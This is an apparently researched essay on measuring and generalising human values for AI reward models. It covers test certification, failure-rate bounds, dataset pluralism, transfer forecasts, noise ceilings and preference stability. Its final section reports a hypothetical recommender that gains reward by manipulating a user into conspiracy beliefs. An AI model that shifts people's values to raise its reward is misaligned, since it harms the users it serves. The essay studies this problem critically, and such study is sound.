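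With two features, a test for a fixed list of decisions needs at most two questions, however long the list is. Each decision sets an upper or lower limit on the same ratio of weights, and only the tightest limit of each kind matters. With more features, each answer rules out half of the possible combinations of weights, and Brown and colleagues use linear programming to find and remove the redundant questions.

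They tried this on a simulated driving task, with a simulated person giving up to 100 preferences between driving trajectories. The best tests separated all the aligned agents from the misaligned ones, and one needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the resulting test was right 72% of the time. The drop isn't surprising, since the method has to estimate people's values before it can generate the test, but 72% is far too low to certify that an agent is aligned.

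Brown and colleagues also proved that two specially built environments can certify a rational agent in infinitely many others. The tester must know the reward of every state (each situation the agent could be in), on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In both environments, the agent can either stay in its current state permanently or gamble on being moved permanently to the best or the worst state.

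Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the tester and the permitted error is 0.05. In the first environment, the gamble offers a 55% chance of the best state, so the agent should stay. In the second, it offers a 65% chance, so the agent should gamble. An agent that does both must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. If it passes in every state, its whole reward function is within 0.05 of the tester's.

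This limits how much the agent can lose in any other environment. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of at most 0.05 per step adds up to at most 0.05/(1 − 0.9), or 0.5, over time. The agent could undervalue the best policy by up to 0.5 and overvalue its own by up to 0.5, so its regret is at most 1.0, out of a best possible total of 10. In general, keeping regret below ε requires an error of no more than ε(1 − γ)/2 in each state, where γ is the discount factor. The argument covers every environment with the same states and rewards because it doesn't depend on where actions lead. Although the test uses only two environments, the tester has to see what the agent does in every state of both.

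The assumption of rationality fails for language models. *STONIC* (2026) describes how GLM-4.7 rated one response highest, chose a different one when asked to compare the responses, and then wrote its own answer, which emphasised safety and control. If the way of asking can change the result this much, a few comparisons aren't enough to predict what the model will write to a user.

A reward model is closer to rational, since it usually gives each answer one fixed score and so ranks answers consistently. But its score is rarely a weighted sum of features that people recognise. Brown and colleagues point out that a neural network can learn the features, with only its last step being a weighted sum. The tester would then have to express their values in terms of thousands of learned features, and the guarantee would not cover anything those features leave out.

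### What passing a test proves

If an agent isn't assumed to be rational, no finite number of questions can certify it exactly. Brown and colleagues prove this with an agent that acts at random. If it does the right thing with probability q each time, it passes n tests with probability qⁿ, which never reaches zero.

The same arithmetic shows what a clean result does prove. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

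p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A team that tests 3,000 cases and sees no failures can conclude that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. It would need about 4,700 cases to reach the same limit if one failed, and about 6,300 if two did. The limit for each domain depends on the number of cases from that domain, so if the team spreads 3,000 cases evenly over ten domains and sees no failures, it can say only that the rate within each domain is below about 1%.

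The cases have to be independent. If the team writes 30 scenarios and makes 100 versions of each by changing names and details, a model that passes one version may well pass them all. In the worst case, the test has only 30 independent cases, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. The same reasoning applies to domains. If a model passes in ten domains picked at random from all those it might be used in, it could still fail in up to 26% of the full set.

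The result also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose a model always fails on patients who would gain more than 15 years, and these make up one in 10,000 patients in the test source. A test on 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including none of them. At a children's hospital where 20% of patients are of this kind, the model would fail on at least 20% of patients. A system that optimises against the model can create an even larger shift, because it may favour options that the model wrongly rates highly (the error-regret mismatch).

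The definition of "failure" must also allow for variation in human judgments, because even a perfect model can't predict every judge's choice. A test that expects no failures should use cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as a choice between two patients who differ only in that one would live much longer. Such cases can rule out gross errors but can't establish whether the model weighs difficult trade-offs as people do.

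### What to test before collection stops

A team should choose test domains based on where the system will be used, even though data from other domains are often easier to set aside. It should choose them before seeing any results, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards to discount a domain where the model failed. For the kidney model, a good choice would be a hospital whose patients differ from those in the survey in age, waiting time and family circumstances. To claim a failure rate below 1% there, the team needs about 300 independent, clear-cut cases from that hospital alone.

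The suite also needs cases that separate pairs of considerations that usually occur together in the data. The team can find some of these pairs by correlating the recorded features. It needs people's help to find the others because, for example, it can't correlate dependents with waiting time if nobody recorded waiting time.

Trade-offs between values need their own test cases. Anthropic has built scenarios that force language models to choose between values, starting from a list of 3,307 values that its Claude models had expressed in conversations. That list contains about 5.5 million pairs, too many for any team to have people judge. It makes sense to test the highest-stakes pairs first, but some of the remaining effort should go to pairs chosen at random, because descriptions predicted side effects poorly in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

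If the system will both compare options and write its own answers, the team should test the same cases in both forms. It should also train a second value model on a separate sample. When the team trains a trial system for people to judge, it should start from scratch, keep the value model frozen and train for as long as the real training will last. The judges should include people from groups that supplied no training data.

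When a model fails in a domain, the team can collect judgments there and add them to the training data. After that, the domain no longer tests the model on new situations, and a good score shows only that the model has learned the cases it was given. The team should therefore set aside several domains at the start and keep at least one out of both training and testing until it believes it can stop collecting data.

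## Does a value model hold for people who were not asked?

The result of a test on new situations still depends on who judges the model's choices. If a hospital's value model learned from doctors, other doctors may well agree with its choices for unfamiliar patients, but their agreement is weak evidence that patients would agree too.

The size of a dataset doesn't show how many people contributed to it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, but only 115 annotators, nearly 1,500 comparisons each. PRISM, a newer dataset, has just 27,172 comparisons, but from 1,500 people. Another 10,000 comparisons from Anthropic's annotators would describe those 115 people more precisely, but wouldn't show how anyone else differs from them.

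Overall accuracy can hide the same problem. Suppose a model predicts the choices of 90% of people with 80% accuracy and those of the other 10% with only 50% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. If more data from the majority raises accuracy for that group to 84%, overall accuracy rises to 80.6%, while accuracy for the minority stays at 50%. If the team instead collected data from the minority and raised accuracy for that group to 80%, overall accuracy would reach only 80%. A team that tracks only overall accuracy would therefore see a larger improvement if it continued to neglect the minority.

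A random sample is unlikely to miss a group altogether, but it may include too few members to learn much about the group. A random sample of about 300 people has a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 1% of the population, but one person can't show what the whole group values. To learn about small groups, a team usually has to recruit extra members and then give their answers less weight in population averages.

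### How much people and countries differ

The Moral Machine, a website about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, was an early attempt to measure moral preferences worldwide. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The site randomly varied nine factors, such as age, sex, size and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected a group's chance of survival.

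Visitors most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Younger characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than older ones, so about three in four choices favoured the young.

The strength of these preferences varied between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, which produced a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was much stronger in the Southern cluster, which consists mainly of Latin American countries and places with French influence. A model trained only on Western judges would therefore tend to overestimate how often people in Eastern countries would sacrifice an older person to save a younger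 one.

Age, gender, education, income, politics and religion mattered less. Among the 492,921 people who answered questions about themselves, no subgroup reversed any of the nine preferences. But these preferences are averages, so a group can favour the young even if many of its members don't.

The sample was enormous but not representative. People chose to visit the website, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that visitors may not match the populations of their countries. Ten times as many visitors would have reduced the random error, which was already tiny, but not the bias from self-selection. The researchers take some reassurance from finding that countries culturally further from the United States also tended to differ more from it in their moral choices, with a correlation of 0.49. They measured cultural distance with the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

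PRISM has far fewer participants but more information about each. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the UK and US censuses. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then talked to language models about topics of their choice, some deliberately controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a sliding scale.

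The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Random samples of 100 people were so noisy that they barely separated the top ten models. Some group differences may reflect the topics people chose rather than what they valued in an answer. But people who asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, still disagreed about the answers.

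Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels of 10 to 100 people from the US sample, found the model each panel rated highest, and calculated how well it suited the whole sample and various groups within it. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. Panels of 100 men chose worse for the population than representative panels of the same size. Judged only by the population average, panels of 100 white people seemed to choose better than representative panels, but they left non-white people worse off.

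### Giving people options that reveal their differences

A more varied group of judges helps only if the options let them express their differences. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers to each. For some requests, the researchers prepared one answer with traditional values, one with secular values and one in between. For others, their answers contrasted self-expression, which emphasises personal autonomy, with survival, which emphasises economic and physical security. The fourth answer was always a standard one from Meta's Llama model.

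In every country, a substantial share of people held each of the four combinations of these values. Yet when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers nearly always expressed secular and self-expressive values. The range of those answers covered only 41% of participants' preferences.

This lack of variety weakens ordinary preference data, because developers usually have models write the answers independently. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four such answers included at least one that expressed traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

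They then tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn. A language model chose between answers to PRISM's prompts as if it held a particular set of values, and they fine-tuned other models on its choices. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions only about half the time. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same language model made the choices and judged the results, so the exact win rates depend on how that model interprets each value.

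If each pair of patients in the kidney survey differed only in years of life gained, recruiting more judges who care intensely about dependents would provide no data on that concern.

Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same answers. In PRISM, only one person judged each prompt.

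### Do reward models adapt to different people?

A developer might describe the user to one reward model and let it adapt, instead of training a reward model for each group. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated users, combining 18 sets of values taken from real World Values Survey responses with 16 sets of style preferences, such as a preference for short or warm answers. Six models then had to pick which of two answers each user would prefer.

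The best models were right more than 99% of the time when they received only the relevant facts about the user, but less than 75% of the time when they received the full profile, with about 200 statements about values. The first figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only answers that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly with the relevant facts. The drop is more informative, because it suggests that the models had trouble separating the relevant facts from the rest of the profile.

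Without a profile, the models favoured secular answers, even though the largest group among the survey's roughly 94,000 respondents, at 41%, combined traditional values with survival values. When a user's values and preferred style favoured different answers, the models chose the style by an average margin of 33 percentage points, unless the instructions ranked the two. A language model wrote the answers, and every simulated user had a clear preference, so real users would probably be harder to predict.

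Biases towards different groups can also cancel out in an average. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave reward models pairs of sentences, one of which confirmed a stereotype while the other contradicted it. One Skywork model preferred the sentence that contradicted the stereotype 49% of the time, which looks neutral. The breakdown by type of stereotype looks quite different:

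| Type of stereotype | Share of pairs in which the model preferred the sentence that contradicted it |
|---|---|
| Gender | 36% |
| Profession | 42% |
| Race | 57% |
| Religion | 60% |

The figure for religion comes from only 78 pairs and could be due to chance. Among 24 models, those with higher scores on a standard benchmark were more likely to reject stereotypes about race and religion, but not about gender. These tests measure how reward models score text about different groups. A team would have to test separately how well the models predict the choices of people in those groups.

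### Forecasting the error in a new population

A team can measure a value model's accuracy for every group it has sampled and still not know how accurate the model will be for groups it has not sampled. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) show how to calculate a forecast interval for a model's error in a new domain, such as the population of another country. The interval will contain the error with at least a stated probability. The method trains a model on one domain, measures its error on each of the others, and repeats this with every domain as the training data. The spread of these errors gives the interval.

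Suppose a team has data from five countries and wants to know how badly a model trained on one of them could do in a sixth. The five countries form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of a training country and a test country. Adding the sixth would make 6 × 5 = 30 pairs. If all six countries are random draws from the same source, the model's error in the sixth country is equally likely to be any of the 30. At least 20 of those are no larger than the worst error the team has seen, so the new error has at least a 20/30, or 67%, chance of being no larger than that.

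In general, suppose the team has n domains, trains on r of them at a time, and sets a limit that a share τ of the observed errors stay within. Then:

probability that the new error is within the limit ≥ τ × (n − r)/(n + 1)

A team that trains on one country at a time needs at least 39 countries for a 95% guarantee, even if it sets the limit at the worst error it has seen. More judgments from the same five countries may improve the model, but they can't raise the guarantee above 67%. Training on four of the five countries at a time may also produce a better model, but it lowers the guarantee to about 17% because each model has only one country left for testing. The true probabilities may be higher than these guarantees.

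The formula assumes that known and new domains are independent draws from the same distribution. This is doubtful for countries in a preference dataset, since researchers often choose them for practical reasons, such as the languages annotators speak. Andrews and colleagues also give a version for domains that differ by a limited amount. If any kind of domain could be up to Γ times more or less common among new domains than among known ones, Γ² replaces the 1 in the formula. With five countries and Γ = 2, the guarantee falls from 67% to 4/9, or 44%.

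Andrews and colleagues applied their method to 44 groups of people who had taken part in experiments on risk. Participants stated the sure sum of money they would find as attractive as a given gamble. The researchers compared simple economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods. When the training and test data came from the same group, both machine-learning methods slightly outperformed the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups.

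The results differed when the test data came from another group. The researchers divided each model's error by the lowest error any of the methods could achieve when fitted to the test group itself. With 81% confidence, this ratio would be between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, which has four adjustable parameters describing how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. For a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, the range was 1.02 to 6.42. Tests within a single group gave almost no indication of how much worse the random forest could do on another group.

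New gambles seem to have caused more of this trouble than new people. Participants in 30 of the groups had judged almost exactly the same gambles, and for those groups the forecast intervals for the error were nearly identical across all the methods. Andrews and colleagues explain the difference with an example. If a group values an even chance of winning $10 or nothing at $3, both an economic model and a decision tree can fit that answer perfectly. For a new gamble that pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, the economic model predicts a value of about $10.80. The decision tree was fitted to only one gamble, so it still predicts $3, even though the new gamble pays at least $10.

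Reward models are also highly flexible, but their pretraining may help them generalise better than a random forest does. A new country usually brings new kinds of questions as well as new people. To tell which causes errors, a team can ask people there some of the original questions along with some local ones.

### Does the same question measure the same thing?

Reusing questions in this way works only if they measure the same thing in both populations, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Suppose judges in one country take "dependents" to mean young children, while those in another also count elderly parents. The second group might give dependents less weight even if it cares as much as the first group about both children and parents. The value model would then record a difference in interpretation as a difference in values. Two populations can also give the same answers for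 different reasons, which would hide a real difference.

For rating scales, a common way to check invariance starts from a simple model of how people answer:

answer = starting point + slope × strength of the value + random error

If people in one country avoid low ratings, their ratings have a higher starting point, so their average will be higher even if they value the thing no more than others do. Researchers check for this by asking several questions about the same value. If one question's starting point or slope differs from the rest in only one country, that question probably doesn't measure the same thing there. But if the starting points of all the questions shift together, researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether people hold different values or just use the scale differently.

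Comparisons avoid part of this problem, because a habit of rating everything highly doesn't affect which of two options a person prefers. But how consistently people choose still matters. Suppose judges at two hospitals have the same priorities, but a confusing translation makes score differences sway the second hospital's judges only half as much. For the second hospital, the model would learn weights of 0.1 for years and 0.25 for dependents, instead of 0.2 and 0.5, and predict that 62% of judges choose patient A instead of 73%. The second hospital's judges would seem to care less about both factors. But a dependent is worth 2.5 years of life at both hospitals, so comparing the ratio of the weights is safer than comparing their sizes.

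As a partial check, Awad and colleagues repeated their analysis using only participants who had relied on the pictures without opening the written descriptions, and found the same three clusters. Translation is therefore unlikely to explain the clusters. Careless answers are also unlikely to explain them, because carelessness would weaken every preference, while the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets but a stronger one for the young. The check can't show that people everywhere understood the pictures the same way, for example when judging which characters had high social status.

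### More people or more cases?

A team with a fixed budget also has to decide how to divide its judgments among people and cases. Suppose it can afford 10,000 judgments to measure the accuracy of a model that is right about 80% of the time. Accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and from case to case with a standard deviation of 20. If P people all judge the same I cases, the variance of the team's estimate is:

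0.01/P + 0.04/I + 0.11/(P × I)

The 0.01 is the variance between people, the 0.04 is the variance between cases, and the 0.11 is everything else. Taking the square root gives the typical error of the estimate:

| How the team uses 10,000 judgments | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 people judge the same 1,000 cases | 3.2 |
| 50 people judge the same 200 cases | 2.0 |
| 1,000 people judge the same 10 cases | 6.3 |
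| 1,000 people judge 10 different cases each | 0.5 |

The last design, which PRISM's resembles, does best because it covers both many people and many cases. But with only one person per case, nobody can tell whether an unexpected answer reflects an unusual value, a hard case or a mistake. Community Alignment deals with this by giving some prompts to at least ten people and letting annotators write other prompts themselves.

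Recruiting a new person usually costs more than asking someone another question. If everyone judges different cases, the most efficient number of judgments per person is:

√((cost of recruiting a person / cost of a judgment) × (variance within a person / variance between people))

In this example, the variance within a person is 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.15. If recruiting someone costs as much as collecting 20 judgments, the best number of judgments per person is √(20 × 15), or about 17. PRISM's participants made a median of 19 comparisons, while Community Alignment's made 67, which is more useful for personalised models that have to learn about individuals.

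Results for small groups remain much less precise. When 1,000 people give 10 judgments each, the typical error is 1.6 points for a group of 100 people but 5 points for a group of 10.

### One model for everyone, or several?

Even with good data on every group, someone has to decide how a system should handle their disagreements. Suppose 90% of judges weigh years at 0.2 and dependents at 0.5, while the other 10% use weights of 0.1 and 1.0. Judges in the first group choose patient A over patient B 73% of the time, and those in the second do so 27% of the time, for an overall rate of 68%. A model that predicts 68% is right about the population but wrong about every judge in it.

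Some decisions require a single answer. When only one patient can receive a kidney, the hospital needs a rule for combining people's views, and more data can't determine which rule is fair. The hospital also doesn't have to follow the majority. Awad and colleagues found that sparing the young was one of the strongest preferences in their data, but they point out that a German ethics commission on automated driving rejected any distinction based on age.

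The case for a single model is weaker for chatbots, which can answer different users differently. In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. However, the most popular model may have served participants who preferred another model almost as well as their favourite did.

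A separate model for each person would require far more data than most people will provide. Lee's formula requires 731 judgments to detect a 56% preference, which is more than ten times the median number of comparisons per person in Community Alignment. Models for individuals therefore have to use data from other people as well.

A large number of models is also hard to check before release. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered exoskeletons, which US regulators treat as medical devices that need software validation and clinical evaluation. They propose a compromise in which the company deploying the robots chooses a manageable number of reward models. An algorithm assigns each user to the model that best explains their ratings of a robot's movements, retrains each model mainly on its own users' ratings, and repeats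 both steps. Other users' ratings keep a small weight, so that a model with few users doesn't overfit to them.

Kim and colleagues report that, in simulations of walking robots with few and noisy ratings, assigning each user to one of K models served users better overall than a single shared model or one model per user. However, the method assigns everyone to a model, including people whom none of the K models fits. If K is too small, it will merge a minority with a larger group.

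Developers could also preserve the disagreement in the model's output. The model might predict that 70% of people would prefer one answer and 30% the other, and someone else would decide what to do about the split. Zhang and colleagues collected several people's judgments on the same prompts partly to support this approach.

How much data a team needs depends on its approach. A team using a single model should choose in advance the rule for combining views, then check that the verdicts hold when it adds people from groups it had barely sampled.

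A team with several models needs enough data to train each one and enough answers from each new user to assign them to the right one. Assigning users from a minority group takes more answers. If the two groups of kidney judges were equally common, the team could be 95% confident that a judge belonged to the second group after the judge chose B over A, or over patients just like A, three times. When that group makes up only 10% of judges, the team needs six such choices.

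To predict how opinion divides, a team needs many people's judgments on the same case. If 70% of a population prefers an answer, the share in a random sample will typically be off by about 14 percentage points with ten people and about 5 with 100. A 70% share can mean either that seven people in ten firmly prefer the answer or that everyone picks it seven times in ten. The team can distinguish these only by asking the same people again.

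## What counts as stable when people change their answers?

Two research teams have asked the same people the same moral questions several times, in both cases about who should get a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants 60 pairs of fictional patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their attributes varied to make the pairs harder to recognise. The team recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for a second, but its results come from the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

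People almost never changed their answers about a pair of patients when nearly everyone agreed, but they did so more often when the pair divided the group. In one such pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The first patient won 53% of the choices, and participants gave their own usual answer 86% of the time on average. According to the paper's abstract, people changed their answers to controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time, but the paper's figures for the four pairs that really split the group are 10% to 14%.

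Participants gave their own more common answer 86% of the time, whereas someone who tossed a coin 20 times would get the more common result only 59% of the time on average. Most participants therefore had a definite leaning, and the 53% share was close to even because they disagreed with one another.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with eight attributes per patient and up to five sessions. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, the analysis covers only the 404 who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. People who stay for three sessions are probably more conscientious than those who leave, so ordinary survey respondents may well change their answers more often.

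Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. For the pair above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. Participants changed their answers most often on pairs that were close calls judging by their other choices, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

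Unreliable answers do limited damage when the choice is close. If a person is torn between two patients, either choice is nearly as good by that person's values, so the regret is small. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients care which of them is chosen. Close calls are also the most informative cases for a learner, and people's answers to them are the least reliable.

### The noise ceiling

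Both teams calculate response stability for one person and one question:

response stability = times the person gave their most frequent answer / times they answered the question

Someone who picks the same patient in 8 of 10 presentations of a pair has a response stability of 80%. With few repeats, this measure makes people look steadier than they are. A participant who tossed a coin each time would score 66% on average over six presentations, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. Comparing answers two at a time avoids this problem, since two coin-toss answers match half the time on average, however many times the pair is repeated.

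Response stability limits how well any model can predict a person. Suppose someone gives their usual answer with probability 0.86, independently each time. The best prediction is always their usual answer, which will be right 86% of the time. More data can't raise that figure, which is the noise ceiling for single answers.

Two sessions agree if the person gives the usual answer in both or the unusual answer in both:

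agreement = 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76

A perfect model therefore matches the person's answers more often than the person does. The model always gives the person's usual answer, so only the answer it is compared with can differ from the usual one, whereas either of two answers from the person can. A team that treated 76% as the ceiling would stop collecting data ten points below what a perfect model could reach.

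To get from agreement back to the ceiling, the team can solve the equation for the probability of the usual answer:

ceiling = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

This formula assumes that people are equally steady on every question. If someone is certain about half of the questions and tosses a coin on the rest, two sessions agree 75% of the time and the true ceiling is also 75%, but the formula gives 85%. With two options and independent answers, the true ceiling always lies between the agreement rate and the formula's result. The team can narrow that range by calculating agreement separately for easy and hard questions.

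Comparing a model's accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers can mislead. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Among pairs where they had initially called one answer much better, the figure was 74%. The paper's reward model predicted such clear preferences with 73% accuracy, but when people agree with themselves 74% of the time, a model could still reach up to 85% accuracy, even before allowing for sampling error. With only 46 of these pairs, the true agreement rate could be from about 61% to 87%, so the model might have almost no room to improve, or it might have 20 points to gain. Measuring an agreement rate of 76% to within three points takes about 780 repeated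 questions, and more if they come from only a few people.

Teams can also estimate a ceiling by comparing people with each other. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), groups of ten people chose between the same pairs of sentences. The researchers predicted each person's choice from the majority of the other nine to get a lower limit on the ceiling, then included the person's own choice in the vote to get an upper limit. This ceiling suits a model that makes the same prediction for everyone, but it is too low for a model that adapts to individuals, because it counts lasting disagreements between people as noise. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models of brain activity, where the ceiling is lower if a model only has to capture what different brains have in common.

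### Is it noise or a poor model?

Asking people the same questions again can show why a learning curve has gone flat. Suppose a model of kidney judgments has stopped improving at 76% accuracy. If people repeat their own answers 90% of the time, the highest accuracy a model could reach is between 90% and 95%, so this model is missing something that people respond to consistently. If people repeat their answers only 64% of the time, the limit is at most about 76%, and the model has reached it.

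*Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) gives the same advice to neuroscientists, who routinely use noise ceilings. If the best model falls short of the ceiling, a better one may exist, but if a model reaches a low ceiling, the experiment may need more sensitive measurements.

One way to measure value data more sensitively is to ask each test question several times and use the majority answer. If people give their usual answer 76% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will match it about 91% of the time. The ceiling for a model tested on majority answers is therefore about 91%, which leaves room to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. But if people remember their earlier answers, their answers won't be independent, so they will seem more stable than they are and the estimated ceiling will be too high. This is why both kidney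 studies shuffled the order of the questions and spread them over several days.

Reaching the ceiling doesn't show that the model is correct. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) explains that researchers can't reject a model that performs about as well as the ceiling, but that more data might reveal its shortcomings. A model can also reach the ceiling on a test that doesn't mention waiting time.

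### Has the person changed, or only the answer?

The noise ceiling treats a person's usual answer as fixed. To find out whether people weighed the patients' attributes differently over time, both teams trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions. Keswani and colleagues corrected this comparison for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

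If two models pick the same patient in 80% of 10,000 random pairs, and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Boerstler and colleagues used the uncorrected share of pairs on which two models agreed. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on about 74%. People therefore seem only slightly more like their past selves than like strangers. However, each session model was built from only about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions. With so few answers, two session models will differ even if the person hasn't changed.

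To allow for this, the team simulated people who followed a fixed rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longest and using other attributes to break ties. Models of different sessions then agreed about 88% of the time. The researchers interpret the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that real participants changed how they decided. But the simulated people always applied their rule consistently. A real person with fixed priorities who answers close calls unpredictably would also produce models that agree less than 88% of the time. A fairer simulation would have included as much inconsistency as the repeated questions revealed.

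Keswani and colleagues have better, though mixed, evidence of change. Model stability was lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. They also divided participants at the median of answer stability and of model stability. In the group with unstable answers and unstable models, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it predicted, a trend that was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. If people were only wavering, the error rate would be high but steady. Increasing carelessness could also explain the rise.

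For models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in that group than in the most stable one. For a language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person wouldn't repeat.

A more direct test would compare repeats within a session with repeats days apart. Values are unlikely to change within half an hour, yet answers do. For *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), 47 people chose among four responses to everyday dilemmas, and when the same dilemma reappeared in the same session they made the same choice only 69% of the time. Such short-term disagreement measures noise, and any further disagreement after several days suggests change. Suppose a person's answers agree 76% of the time within a session and 68% of the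 time a week apart. If a share c of their usual answers has reversed, then:

0.68 = 0.76 × (1 − c) + 0.24 × c

This gives c ≈ 0.15, so about 15% of the usual answers have changed. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice per session, so their design allows this comparison.

### Which changes should a model follow?

Once a team knows that people's usual answers have changed, it has to decide which answers to learn from. Keswani and colleagues found that about half of participants had stable answers, and that these participants relied more and more on the attribute that mattered most to them. Participants with unstable answers kept using many attributes.

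The shift towards one attribute has at least three possible explanations. People may have been tired, in which case the model should ignore the later answers. They may have adopted a shortcut to get through 60 pairs, which also favours the earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they really cared about, which favours the later ones. The choices look the same in all three cases, so the team needs other evidence:

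- If the cause is fatigue, the old answers should return when people are rested, for example at the start of the next session.
- If the cause is a shortcut, people should consider more attributes when they have only five pairs to judge and plenty of time.
- If the cause is reflection, the new answers should survive both of these tests, and people should still endorse them after seeing their old answers next to the new ones.

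Participants' own accounts make the shortcut explanation more plausible. Those who completed all five sessions rated how much each attribute had influenced them. These ratings differed most from their choices in the two groups with stable answers, probably because those participants said several attributes mattered but used only a few. The difference between groups was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that very consistent answers can come from people who have stopped applying some of their own values. Self-reports aren't conclusive, though, since Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.4 between the values people claimed on a questionnaire and those their choices expressed.

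Some answers may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They call this a non-attitude, an answer people give because someone asked. They examined 44 cases in which PRISM participants rated identical replies at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as non-attitudes. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

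Discarding inconsistent judges can change the verdict as well as reduce the noise. In a dataset where 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot, the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's view of harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The link between consistency and higher ratings may be partly arithmetic, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. In the kidney data, such filtering would favour people who had narrowed their attention to a few attributes.

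### When the system changes the person

A person's values can also change because of the AI system that is learning them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system whose user, Bob, dislikes conspiracy theories. If the system shows him enough of them, he becomes a believer and wants more. Judged by Bob's values at the time, the first recommendation scores −100 and each later one scores 100. From the third recommendation on, a system that maximises the total of these scores does better by converting him.

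Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence by comparing a person's values with how they would have developed without it. A team could estimate this with a control group. If 20% of usual answers reverse over three months among people who use the system, and 12% reverse among similar people who don't, the system accounts for about 8 percentage points. That figure doesn't show whether the influence was bad, since people use tutors and therapists partly because they want to change.

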